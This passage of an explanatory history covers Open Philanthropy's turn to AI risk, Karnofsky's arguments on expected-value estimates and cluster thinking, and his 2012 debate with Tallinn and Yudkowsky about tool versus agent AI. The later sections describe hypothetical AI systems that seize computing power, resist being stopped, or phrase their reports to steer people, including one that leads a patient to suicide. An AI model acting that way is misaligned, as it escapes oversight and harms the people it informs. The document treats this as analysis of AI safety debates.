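The couple also controlled the foundation that paid for most of the grants. Good Ventures has no employees, and its board consists of Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital, according to Good Ventures' *Governance*. After Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell, the couple sat on its boards too. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, quotes an older statement by Open Philanthropy that it "remains independent from Good Ventures", made when Moskovitz chaired the board of its non-profit arm. By 2025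 Tuna chaired both of its boards, and the couple were covering its running costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*. Open Philanthropy was independent in that it hired its own staff and hoped to advise other donors, but it could hardly have gone against the couple's wishes.

Tuna and Moskovitz could therefore have stopped the move into AI, but it isn't known whether they did anything to start it. They don't mention the 2016 decision in their founders' letter, Moskovitz's 2025 interview with Stratechery or a 2026 interview with Tuna. Tuna presumably approved that year's AI grants, as she did others, but the priority was mainly a commitment of staff time. There is no public account of whether she argued for the priority, questioned it or simply agreed, or of what Moskovitz said about it at the time.

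Tuna certainly knew that AI risk was going to become a priority. AI was among the catastrophic risks the team was examining in December 2014, although Cha reported that biosecurity looked more ready for investment. A year later, five months before Karnofsky announced the priority, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune* (2015) included AI risk among the causes the couple's money was already supporting.

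### The donors and AI

The couple invested in building AI well before Open Philanthropy worked on its risks. In August 2012 Good Ventures LLC, an investment firm founded by Moskovitz that passes its profits to the foundation, led a $15 million funding round for a Californian start-up called Vicarious. The company was writing software based on how the human brain works, starting with a system that interpreted photographs and videos. Vicarious later described artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, as its "finish line". Moskovitz had also taken part in an earlier round, as The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz* (2012) reported, and he now joined the company's board.

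Good Ventures (2012) published the announcement, which quoted both donors. Moskovitz thought the technology could "improve all lives and revolutionize every industry". Tuna considered it "essential that the right people bring this technology into the world". Neither mentioned accidents, but Tuna's remark suggests that she could imagine the wrong people bringing it into the world, which is close to the worry about misuse that Karnofsky described in 2016.

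Moskovitz has since admitted that he dismissed AI risk as "sci-fi" when he and Tuna were starting to give money to people close to the effective altruism community, who took the subject very seriously. He told Stratechery that he had expected developers to build advanced AI on computers disconnected from the internet, and to turn it off if there was a problem. He now calls this "so dumb", because connecting AI to the internet was the first thing developers did.

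Moskovitz's doubts about the technology lasted longer. Around the time of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, he thought that language models could not do mathematics and would never improve enough by growing larger. He made predictions on this basis, checked them later and found that he had been completely wrong. If he remembers correctly, he still doubted what became the leading approach to AI three years after Open Philanthropy, which he funded, made AI risk a priority. He may have supported the work anyway, since he could doubt that approach and still think it wise to prepare for powerful AI built in other ways.

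Tuna tells a similar story. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, she said that for most of her career as a donor her heart was in global health. She was glad that colleagues were working on AI safety, but "didn't fully feel the urgency the way they did". She changed her mind because she watched AI improve year after year and trusted the colleagues who were closest to it, not because of any single argument.

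Tuna has also argued for funding AI safety work because companies have very strong commercial incentives to make AI more capable and no comparable incentive to make it safe. She compared AI with nuclear power in her interview with Forbes India. In her view, early accidents led American regulators to stifle the nuclear industry, and more thoughtful rules at the beginning might have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation.

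These are good reasons, but Tuna gave them in 2025 and 2026, when companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Few people took the danger seriously when Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant in 2015, according to TIME's *Cari Tuna* (2024). Tuna's other explanation, that she and Moskovitz relied on the judgement of people they trusted, fits that period better.

Tuna has said that she missed the urgency of AI risk, and Moskovitz that he had thought it was science fiction. These admissions are probably honest, because donors who wanted to seem far-sighted would be unlikely to make them. The couple do have a reason to care how their early work on AI looks. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 and is an observer on its board. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. The couple had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year, partly to dispel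 any appearance of a conflict of interest.

### Did two donors' tastes set the agenda?

William Schambra of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, has been one of the harshest critics of Open Philanthropy's approach. He called attempts to calculate how many future lives a donor might save by preventing catastrophes "a total crock". He thinks every foundation should spend at least 10 percent of its money close to home, where its staff can see the results. Jon Behar, who once served on GiveWell's board, worried about who was making the decisions. He told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the leaders of effective altruism were disproportionately young, from elite backgrounds and short of other perspectives.

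The donors' choices mattered more because Open Philanthropy looked for neglected causes, and in a small field it could easily become the dominant funder. By 2018 it had given $47 million to farm animal welfare, where the whole movement had previously spent no more than $25 million a year. Its grants paid for about 190 jobs and steered activists away from promoting veganism and towards campaigning for better conditions for chickens. AI safety was also a small field in 2015, so Open Philanthropy's money could shape it in the same way.

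Open Philanthropy said it ranked causes by stated criteria and published its reasoning. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that the method was "not super-quantitative but definitely systematic", and that the team had put its spreadsheets online. Using these criteria, the team rejected some causes the donors might have liked. Asteroids were among the couple's earliest ideas, but the team dropped them after learning that NASA already tracks the big ones. Karnofsky thought other issues of similar importance were more neglected and more tractable than climate change, so it did not become a priority.

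Tuna and Moskovitz had interests of their own and funded some of them separately from Open Philanthropy. They invested in Breakthrough Energy Ventures, Bill Gates's climate fund, and in 2016 announced $20 million to help elect Democrats. They also gave $5 million to Zuckerberg's school reforms in Newark, a gift Open Philanthropy did not vet.

Applying the criteria still required judgments about how much future people counted, a question that had also come up with farm animals, and about how tractable a problem like AI was when nobody had yet made much progress on it. Karnofsky acknowledged that hiring shaped the list too. Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger all identified as effective altruists in 2018, and their causes resembled the movement's. A team with other values could have applied the same three criteria and chosen different causes.

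Moskovitz and Tuna influenced the choice of causes mostly by choosing whom to trust. They picked advisers who shared their values and, rather than impose their own tastes, let those advisers lead them into AI risk, a field that neither of them yet found urgent. Tuna's personal preference would have favoured global health, and Moskovitz thought the danger from AI was science fiction.

Publishing the reasoning gave outsiders a chance to object, but people who want money from a funder have good reason to keep quiet. Karnofsky recognised the problem, and told Wiblin and Harris that if someone was too worried to criticise him, he might keep doing the wrong thing and never find out. Good Ventures was the largest funder of the podcast on which he said this. When Stanford Social Innovation Review asked people about Open Philanthropy's interest in the distant future, the founder of one non-profit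 said he was more concerned about a mother watching her child die of diarrhoea than about someone not yet born. He asked the magazine not to print his name because he hoped to work with Open Philanthropy.

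## Why did GiveWell distrust explicit expected-value estimates?

In August 2011, three weeks before he announced GiveWell Labs, Karnofsky published GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. In it he argued against choosing charities by writing down a formula for the good each would do, filling it in with guesses, and giving to whichever came out highest. He thought donors who did this were making a mistake about probability, because a rough estimate should be corrected before anyone acts on it, often by far more than these donors imagined.

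Karnofsky objected to treating the output of a crude formula as if it were the true expected value, not to expected value as a goal.

The dispute went back to 2010, when Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) defended a charity called Deworm the World. Crouch was at Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give to highly effective charities. Deworm the World spent about 74 percent of its money on deworming programmes in Kenya and India, and a standard reference work put the cost of deworming at $3.40 per year of healthy life saved. Crouch calculated that even if the charity wasted the rest of its money, the cost would be $3.40 / 0.74, or about $4.60. That was still slightly better than the most optimistic figure for treating tuberculosis, so he thought donors could recommend the charity without finding out what the rest of its work achieved. Karnofsky replied that Crouch was taking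 the $3.40 literally, and that he knew of no analysis by Giving What We Can of how wrong the figure might be.

Karnofsky thought this kind of reasoning led to absurd choices. Someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should obviously do it. But if that person guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, then by the formula they should let the child drown and give the money to research. Charities would also have a reason to advertise impressive theoretical figures and hide their actual results, because donors who reasoned this way would not mark them down for secrecy. Karnofsky trusted these objections more than the mathematical argument he gave after them, and wrote that he would probably stand by them even if the mathematics was flawed.

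### How the adjustment works

Karnofsky's simplest example was BeerAdvocate, a website where users score beers out of five. The average score was then 3.66, and the site in effect added ten imaginary reviews at that average to each beer before ranking it. A beer with three perfect scores therefore got (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or about 3.97. A beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 got about 4.70, so it ranked higher, as most drinkers would think it should.

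The three perfect scores may be *unbiased*, meaning they are as likely to be too low as too high, and still predict the next score badly. Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, accepted this point in the comments and compared it to IQ tests. If someone scores 150 on one test, we should expect a lower score on the next, because true scores of 150 are so rare that luck probably explains part of the result.

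For charities, Karnofsky replaced the number of reviews with two quantities. The *prior* is the range of values a person thinks likely before seeing the estimate, based on what else they know about similar actions. The *estimate error* is the gap between the estimate and the true value. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the case where both follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve that roughly describes people's heights.

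Call the mean of the prior m and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, s₀. Call the estimate e and the standard deviation of its error sₑ. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the prior probability of each possible value v by the probability of getting the estimate e if v were the truth. The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, and its peak lies where (v − m) / s₀² equals (e − v) / sₑ². Solving for v gives the adjusted value:

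adjusted value = m + (e − m) × s₀² / (s₀² + sₑ²)

The fraction at the end determines how far to move from the prior toward the estimate. It is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very rough one. Suppose a donor expects a typical grant to do 1 unit of good, with a spread of 1, and then sees an estimate of 1,000.

| Standard deviation of the error | Share of the gap that survives | Adjusted value |
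|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 990 |
| 1 | 50% | 500.5 |
| 10 | 1% | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 1.001 |

In the last row the error is as large as the claim, so the true value could easily be zero or 2,000, and the donor should treat the grant as an ordinary one. If someone makes an equally crude calculation and claims a million, with an error of a million, the adjusted value falls to 1.000001. A bigger claim can lead to a lower adjusted value because the formula uses the square of the error. Here the claim is a thousand times larger, but the squared error is a million times larger.

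### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky used this result to answer a puzzle that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described in 2007 and called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. The victim thinks the stranger is lying but can't be certain. If the victim gives the threat any fixed probability, however small, the stranger can name a number of people so large that paying has the higher expected value. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God. People now use it for any case in which a tiny, unsupported probability of an enormous payoff determines the result of an expected-value calculation.

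Karnofsky had met similar reasoning outside philosophy. Many people told him that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because saving humanity is so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. He later wrote, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, that for some time he had thought he mainly disagreed with most of MIRI's supporters about this reasoning. MIRI itself had consistently opposed such arguments. He raised the problem again in his 2012 case against donating to MIRI.

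To model the mugging, Karnofsky set the mean of the prior at 0 and its spread at 1, and supposed that someone claims a value of X with an error that is also X. The adjusted value is then X / (X² + 1). A claim of 1 is adjusted to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the mugger's threat gets less weight as he threatens more people. This matched Karnofsky's intuition that a threat to harm one person deserves more attention than the same man's threat to harm a hundred.

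It also explains why he disliked rough discounts. A donor who thinks a claimed value of a million is 99.99 percent likely to be worthless might count it as 100. The formula gives one millionth, so even that steep discount overvalues the claim by a factor of 100 million.

### What happens with a different prior

Ord agreed that donors should adjust their estimates, but he thought the mugger's case called for a different distribution. A normal curve has thin tails, so it gives extreme values almost no probability. If the prior has a mean and standard deviation of 1, the chance that a given grant is worth more than 10 is less than one in a billion billion. A donor who starts with that prior has almost ruled out outstanding grants before evaluating any.

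Karnofsky noted that donors could apply the same formula to the logarithms of grants' values, so that each standard deviation multiplies or divides the value by a fixed factor. Suppose the median grant is worth 1 and one standard deviation is a factor of ten. About two thirds of grants then lie between 0.1 and 10, and roughly one in 740 is worth more than 1,000. Before the donor sees any estimate, a grant's expected value is the mean, about 14, which is well above the median because a few very good grants pull it up.

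| Claim | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | a factor of 10 | 32 | 119 |
| 1,000 | a factor of 1,000 | 2 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | a factor of 10 | 1,000 | 3,764 |
| 1,000,000 | a factor of 1,000 | 4 | 43 |

Very crude claims still lose nearly all their value, and a claim of a million with an error of a factor of 1,000 shrinks to 43. But that is about twice what the crude claim of 1,000 is worth, whereas on the ordinary scale the larger claim was worth less. The larger claim is worth less, as Karnofsky found, only if the error factor grows along with the claim. With an error of a factor of a million, the claim of a million is worth about 19. Assuming that the error grows this way may be reasonable for a man who says he has magic powers, but it is less obviously right for a calculation in which each step is supported by some evidence.

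Another reader, Guy Srinivasan, pointed out that Amodei's write-up had confused the mean of the error with its median on the logarithmic scale. He redid the calculation in a spreadsheet and found that the main point still held. It was very hard to get a large adjusted value from a sufficiently uncertain estimate.

Fatter tails weaken the argument more. Large personal fortunes roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given amount falls by the same factor each time the amount doubles. If the value of grants does too, and the error is a fixed factor, the adjustment divides every large estimate by the same number. A claim a thousand times larger than another is still a thousand times larger after the adjustment, so the mugger can again win by naming a bigger number.

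Karnofsky answered that normal and log-normal curves were more reasonable for extinction risks than Ord believed, and that most of his argument did not depend on them. He was right that donors should discount a rough estimate more than a precise one, which holds under any sensible prior. But his answer to Pascal's mugging depends on the shape of the curve, and nobody has enough data on attempts to save humanity to know that shape.

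### Guesswork in the prior

The spread of the prior also matters. David Barry, a reader, took a published cost of $100 per life saved by treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, and assumed that only the best 5 percent of charities could match it. He calculated that a typical charity would then cost about $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95 percent of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, which he took to be GiveWell's view, or $260 if they differ by a factor of ten, as he thought Giving What We Can would say. The two groups' estimates for a typical charity could therefore differ by a factor of 17 because of their priors alone.

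Karnofsky had seen the same problem with beer ratings. He believed that BeerAdvocate had once added more than ten average reviews to each beer's actual reviews, and that when it reduced the number, obscure beers overtook the famous ones at the top of the list. With charities, he wasn't even sure which average to use, because a deworming charity could be grouped with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general.

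Karnofsky concluded that donors should usually make the adjustment by judgement, because he believed he drew on far more experience than he could write down and that a formula would leave most of it out. He admitted that people can use gut feelings as an excuse for believing what they want. Tobi Fankhänel, another reader, cited research by the psychologist Robyn Dawes in which simple formulas predicted better than experts' overall judgement in many fields. Karnofsky accepted that this was sometimes true but thought it had little to do with expected-value calculations, which are often complicated and full of guesses. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that his unwritten guesses were any better.

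Amodei defended the post on broader grounds. He thought expected value was a sound goal but a bad working method, and compared using it to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on earth. Among catastrophic risks, he took asteroids and nuclear war seriously, but thought most of the extreme technologies people worried about were poorly understood and relatively far off, and that in some cases it wasn't clear the threat was real. Beckstead, who later worked on AI risk with Karnofsky, disagreed and considered the best available calculation "by far the most important input" into a large philanthropic decision.

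A commenter, Jonah S., warned about missing a real outlier. If some charities do thousands of times more good than others, finding one of them matters more than avoiding any number of small mistakes, and intuition is bad at telling a thousand from a million. Under Karnofsky's method, the one way to identify an outlier is to gather more evidence, preferably of several unrelated kinds. In the first table, a single estimate of 1,000 with an error of 10 was adjusted to only 10.9. If a hundred independent estimates agreed on 1,000, their combined error would be 1 and the adjusted value would rise to 500.5. Researchers can approximate this for bed nets by running more trials, but they can't for a catastrophe that has never happened, so even a correct warning about one might stay discounted for a long time.

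### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

By 2014 Karnofsky was relying less on the formula. That June he set out a broader version of his view in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In *sequence thinking*, a person uses one model of the world, breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess at each answer and accepts whatever follows. In *cluster thinking*, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, then draws a conclusion from each and weighs these conclusions against each other.

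Karnofsky compared an imaginary charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. His sequence thinker halves the estimate for vaccines twice, once for weak evidence and once for possible incompetence. He cuts the estimate for space research by 95 percent for uncertainty, then by 75 percent for possible incompetence, 80 percent because experts prefer vaccines, and another 95 percent because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. These cuts divide the space estimate by 8,000 and the vaccine estimate by four. But if the value of filling other planets with people made the original space estimate more than 2,000 times the vaccine estimate, the sequence thinker still chooses space research. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point for space research, sees that firmer considerations all favour vaccines,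 and chooses vaccines.

Cluster thinking limits the weight of each perspective according to its *robustness*, which Karnofsky loosely defined as the odds that its conclusion would survive more information and better thinking. He called this limit "sandboxing". A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as fighting poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. He also wanted stronger support for stranger conclusions, a principle he called "regression to normality". A cluster thinker can keep a poorly understood probability from settling the matter without believing that the speculative outcome is very unlikely.

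Karnofsky gave several reasons to expect cluster thinking to produce better decisions. One was that a single missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long argument. For example, the economist Robin Hanson had justified paying to have his body frozen after death by listing ten conditions for its success and giving each a probability of 50 to 80 percent. If one of them deserved a probability of one in 100,000, his case would fail. Karnofsky also imagined a drunk man who concludes that he should jump from a height. The man would be wise to distrust any argument for doing something extreme, because he would be using the same impaired mind to decide how far to discount this one.

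He also drew support from work on forecasting. The election forecaster Nate Silver and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that forecasters do well when they combine many viewpoints and worry about straying far from everyone else. This is good evidence for questions such as who will win an election, where forecasters soon learn whether they were right, but weaker evidence for choosing causes, because nearly all the good may come from a few unusual bets and the results may take decades to appear.

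Robert Wiblin, who later interviewed Karnofsky for the 80,000 Hours podcast, illustrated this weakness in the comments on GiveWell's post. He imagined a donor who rejects space research while believing that the solar system is all there is. Astronomers then discover 100 billion galaxies, but the donor's decision doesn't change, because the donor had already given the argument from the size of space its maximum weight. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinkers would fail less often, but in the cases where the most was at stake, so their median result might improve while their average got worse.

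Karnofsky disagreed, and referred Wiblin to a technical supplement he had published with the post. But the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt noticed that its worked example presented medians as if they were expected values. Karnofsky admitted he had known about the difference and neglected to explain it. The true expected values were so much higher that even the models he had labelled pessimistic made the action look very good. He said the expected values followed the same pattern as the medians, but the example was a poor answer to Wiblin's complaint that cluster thinking might improve the median at the expense of the average.

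Beckstead worried about important but uncertain considerations. He wrote that if someone can imagine a way for an action to cause a nuclear meltdown, that possibility should be able to outweigh firmer but trivial points about rudeness or company policy. Karnofsky made his own view more flexible in reply. He said extremely uncertain arguments should matter only a little, but moderately certain ones could matter a lot if the stakes were very high, and highly certain ones could matter overwhelmingly.

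Another reader, Helen Toner, asked how anyone could tell cluster thinking from rationalisation, in which a person who loses one argument produces another. Karnofsky said it was often hard, and that he had mistaken each for the other. This was awkward for his organisation, which hoped outsiders would check its reasoning. He had already conceded that sequence thinking was easier to write down and criticise, and that cluster thinkers often couldn't name everything that influenced them.

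### What the 2014 view allowed

In 2011 Karnofsky wrote that donors should more or less discard an extravagant claim with no good grounds. Speculative causes therefore seemed unlikely to get funding until someone produced much better evidence for them. In 2014 he still refused to allocate money based on a single enormous, uncertain estimate, but he gave three reasons for funding speculative causes.

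He had come to think that sequence thinking was better for finding new ideas and understanding a subject deeply. He believed that people in effective altruism gave too little weight to what seemed normal, but that most other people gave it far too much, and that on balance the world needed more sequence thinking. He expected most of the ideas it produced to be flawed at first, but thought they could still be worth betting on if the bet helped people test and improve them and didn't get in the way of more promising ones. GiveWell itself had begun this way. Its founders expected many of their theories about how to influence donors to be wrong, and acted on them to find out.

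A large funder could also make several such bets at once. One cause might be best if future generations matter enormously, and another if animals suffer as much as people do. Karnofsky thought a funder could rationally support both without settling either question. It could therefore fund work on a remote catastrophe without accepting that this work outweighed everything else.

Finally, Karnofsky would give a speculative argument more weight if it became less uncertain. He explained that he might see nothing wrong with an argument and still not act on it. People could change his mind by investigating the argument's assumptions or by showing that quite different lines of reasoning led to the same conclusion. He admitted that he had sometimes failed to notice when people had already done this work. His list of ideas he had wrongly resisted included the views of long-term-focused effective altruists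 on which global catastrophic risks were most worrying. He had at first taken these views for naive chains of logic, but now believed that their proponents had researched them more thoroughly than he had thought.

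## Why did Holden Karnofsky reject giving to AI risk in 2012?

Karnofsky took the dangers of AI seriously before 2012, but he thought giving money to the Singularity Institute was a poor way to reduce them. He first came across the idea of AI risk in 2007, as he later recalled in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. By 2010 GiveWell's followers were asking him about the institute, and that June he answered in a short post, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), named after the institute's annual conference. He wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think the institute offered donors a strong opportunity to do good.

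At that point he knew the issue only from two blogs and from talking to the institute's president, Michael Vassar. He planned to attend that year's summit and learn more. In January 2012 a reader asked whether his position was still the same, and he said it was. He had interviewed the institute's representatives in the meantime, and they had implied that they didn't have room for more funding. Later they implied that they did, but showed no interest in explaining this to him in detail.

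### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky first worked out his technical objections in an argument with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the institute. They spoke by phone on 10 May 2011, with Amodei also on the call, then exchanged emails until late June. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the whole exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*.

Tallinn put the chance that an AI disaster would kill us in double digits. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who would rather try an uncertain cure than do nothing. Karnofsky thought the institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet. When Tallinn said it was like defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that the actions people associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off.

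The emails were mostly about one imaginary machine, which Karnofsky called the "Google Maps AGI". (In this debate AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way.) Google Maps compares routes and shows the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work in the same way, and wrote a short program to show what he meant. In simplified form, it runs like this:

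```
goal = work out what the user wants
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = how well the outcome meets the goal
    remember the action if its score is the best so far
report(best action)
```

If a programmer replaced "report" in the last line with "carry out", the machine would do the same calculation but act on its own conclusions. With "report", a person sees the plan, examines its likely consequences and decides what to do. Karnofsky believed that only the prediction step had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

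Tallinn thought the danger lay in that step. He asked what would stop a machine from grabbing more computing power to answer a very hard question. Karnofsky replied that prediction was just a calculation on a fixed set of data, so the machine would have no reason to interfere in the world.

Tallinn also argued that anyone could turn the machine into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program. For example, the program could repeatedly query the machine for data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, then send that data. Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands. But he thought that a greedy or malicious owner would ignore the institute's research, and that a well-meaning owner who accepted checks from other people would be safe without it.

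They also disagreed about how people would build such a machine. Tallinn expected developers to use early versions to write better ones, because software teams are always short of good programmers. Karnofsky expected people to work out how the human mind makes predictions and then run the same method on faster hardware. He pointed out that people had written the best chess programs, and that no program had taught itself to play at that level from the rules alone.

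By the end, Tallinn thought Karnofsky's view required that the first AGI be of the Google Maps kind, that it have no side effects, and that nobody could use it to build a more dangerous kind. He put the probability of all three at less than 10 percent, and probably less than 1 percent once he considered other evidence. Karnofsky answered that this wasn't quite his position. He thought more limited AI systems would most likely make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI.

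### The case against the institute's theory

In May 2012, Karnofsky published his full critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, only on Less Wrong, a discussion site popular with the institute's supporters. GiveWell supported the decision not to recommend the institute, but the arguments were his alone. Amodei, Beckstead, Hassenfeld and Tuna read a draft, but he noted that this did not mean they agreed with it.

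He began by restating the institute's argument as he understood it. Someone may build an AGI within 20 to 100 years. It will probably have a *utility function*, a rule that scores possible states of the world, and act to bring about the highest-scoring state. People will not be able to stop it. Since the things people value are a tiny part of what is possible, nearly any utility function would lead to disaster. So before anyone builds an AGI, researchers need a theory of how to make its utility function "Friendly", meaning reasonably in harmony with what humans want.

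Karnofsky's first objection was that an AGI with a supposedly Friendly utility function would still be extraordinarily dangerous. He imagined that the institute had built one, had a formal argument that it was safe, and had asked a hundred brilliant experts to check it. He still put the chance of catastrophe at over 90 percent if the institute switched it on. He admitted he had no tight argument for this number, but he quoted a Less Wrong user, Wei Dai, who had pointed out that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still produced security proofs that were wrong or used the wrong definition of security.

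An AGI's designers could also express their values correctly and find that those values had terrible consequences. Or the AGI might have good goals but misunderstand the world, and nobody would notice until it had made large changes. Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and learn from the results, and the institute seemed to him to be planning "the world's largest bet" on an untested theory.

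Karnofsky thought it would be much safer to build a *tool*, which produces information for a person to use or ignore, than an *agent*, which takes actions to maximise some quantity. His main example was again Google Maps. Users who dislike its route can change the settings, and the program has no goal that tricking them would serve. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television, but its operators could just as easily have had it display its best answers with a score for each.

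Karnofsky complained that the institute had published almost nothing about this possibility. Its writers discussed an "oracle", but they usually meant a confined machine with goals of its own. Two papers that supporters had recommended to him were also written on the assumption that an AGI would be an agent, and one included having goals in its definition of AI. He believed that nearly all software could run as a tool, so he wanted to know why AGI would be different.

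Many of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that they expected an AGI to emerge from a program that rewrote its own code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that programmers could stop the rewriting after a set number of rounds and end up with another tool. Others said that competing teams would build agents to gain power. He thought anyone that reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the world would need security measures to stop them. He concluded that the institute's work was far more likely to have no effect on the risk of extinction than to change it, but that any change would be an increase.

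His last main objection was that the institute's scenario was much more specific than it looked. Computers already outdid people at some tasks, and the list was growing steadily. He saw no good argument for a sudden jump from such systems to AGI. If limited systems came first, they might help people study AI safety so well that earlier theories became useless, or they might change the world beyond recognition. In practice, programmers had trouble separating intelligence from helpfulness. As far as Karnofsky knew, the only way to judge the intelligence of Apple's assistant Siri was by how much it helped people. He thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

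Karnofsky also had more familiar doubts, such as whether AGI was close enough to matter or would be as powerful as the institute believed. He wondered whether a hostile AGI would bargain with people instead of attacking them, since people would like to be rid of mosquitoes and have not managed it. But he wrote that if these had been the only objections, he would have found the institute's case strong enough to justify investment.

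### The case against the organisation

The institute was trying something new and had no past results to evaluate, so Karnofsky felt he had to judge its people. He knew some readers would find this mean-spirited.

Karnofsky thought a group making such important claims should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters pointed to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no public statement from either that endorsed the institute's specific views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions.

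The institute also lacked achievements that outsiders could recognise. In 2011 Karnofsky had suggested that it develop something commercially useful, such as translation or speech recognition software, to bring in money and test its ideas. Tallinn thought this was like insisting that a cure for a terminal disease also have another use. That is a reasonable answer if the institute's work succeeds, but Karnofsky wanted a way to tell whether it could.

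Karnofsky was particularly bothered that the institute's staff and supporters seemed to consider themselves unusually rational. They cited the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on clear thinking. Karnofsky had read and enjoyed most of them, but he compared them to good essays about basketball, which don't prove that the writer can play. He feared that when people didn't accept the institute's arguments, it blamed their poor reasoning when it should have been improving the arguments. Its staff also seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI, including training people to be more rational.

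Karnofsky also cited a 2009 theft of $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget for that year. He thought that a small organisation with decent controls shouldn't lose that large a share of its budget to theft, and that the institute had never properly explained what happened.

Karnofsky did admire the sincerity of many people at the institute and the value they placed on being right rather than polite. He also thought its new leaders were an improvement, though they had not been there long enough for him to judge them.

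### "Even a chance"

Many supporters told Karnofsky that these faults mattered little because, with humanity at stake, even a tiny chance of success would make the institute a good investment. He considered this argument a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to his earlier posts.

Karnofsky had already argued about it with Beckstead in the comments on GiveWell's 2010 post. Beckstead compared work on extinction to voting. A voter in some American swing states has roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, but nobody thinks that people who vote in an important election are falling for Pascal's mugging. If a donor had the same chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the expected benefit would be large. With seven billion people alive, a one-point reduction would save 70 million lives on average, so a one in ten million chance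 of achieving it would be worth about seven lives.

Karnofsky replied that he didn't object to small probabilities. He would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he had real confidence in the numbers, but with the institute he didn't. He found its case so unpersuasive that he couldn't comfortably put its chance of success above any threshold, however low. He suspected that people gave such claims a noticeable probability only because the human brain can't handle a small enough one.

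Beckstead thought people could often set a minimum for a probability without knowing its exact value. For example, he had no idea how the copper market would be doing in 30 years, but he was sure it had at least a one in a thousand chance of doing really well. This is a good argument about the chance that a danger exists, but Karnofsky doubted that a particular charity could reduce the danger. The argument is weaker there because the charity might do nothing or even make things worse.

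Karnofsky was also troubled that the argument hardly depended on any facts. Supporters could make it equally well for almost any group that said it was trying to prevent extinction, whatever its plan. In 2012 he cited comments by Vassar and Yudkowsky, who also rejected the argument. By his account, they wanted support only from people who thought the institute was a strong organisation with strong arguments.

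He still thought preventing global catastrophes was a promising cause. Donors who wanted to give to it immediately could put their money in a donor-advised fund and wait for a better group. He believed that withholding money would do more for the institute's mission than donating, because it would give the institute or a rival a reason to improve.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised replies. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, designated three texts totalling 13,940 words. Yudkowsky wrote one of them in June 2012, and his reply was limited to tool AI.

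His main point was that describing a safe machine in English is much easier than programming one. The program Karnofsky described would consider every possible action, which no real program could do. Even the Rubik's Cube had taken researchers decades, including 15 years to get from proving that some positions need at least 20 moves to finding a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A machine that outperformed humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. That would make it far less like Google Maps and much harder for its designers to predict.

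Reporting the plan would be difficult too. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible moves. If an AGI recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer, scientists may have no way to check that the resulting protein will fold as predicted. Its designers could tell it to prefer plans that people understand, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on people. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine reports that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

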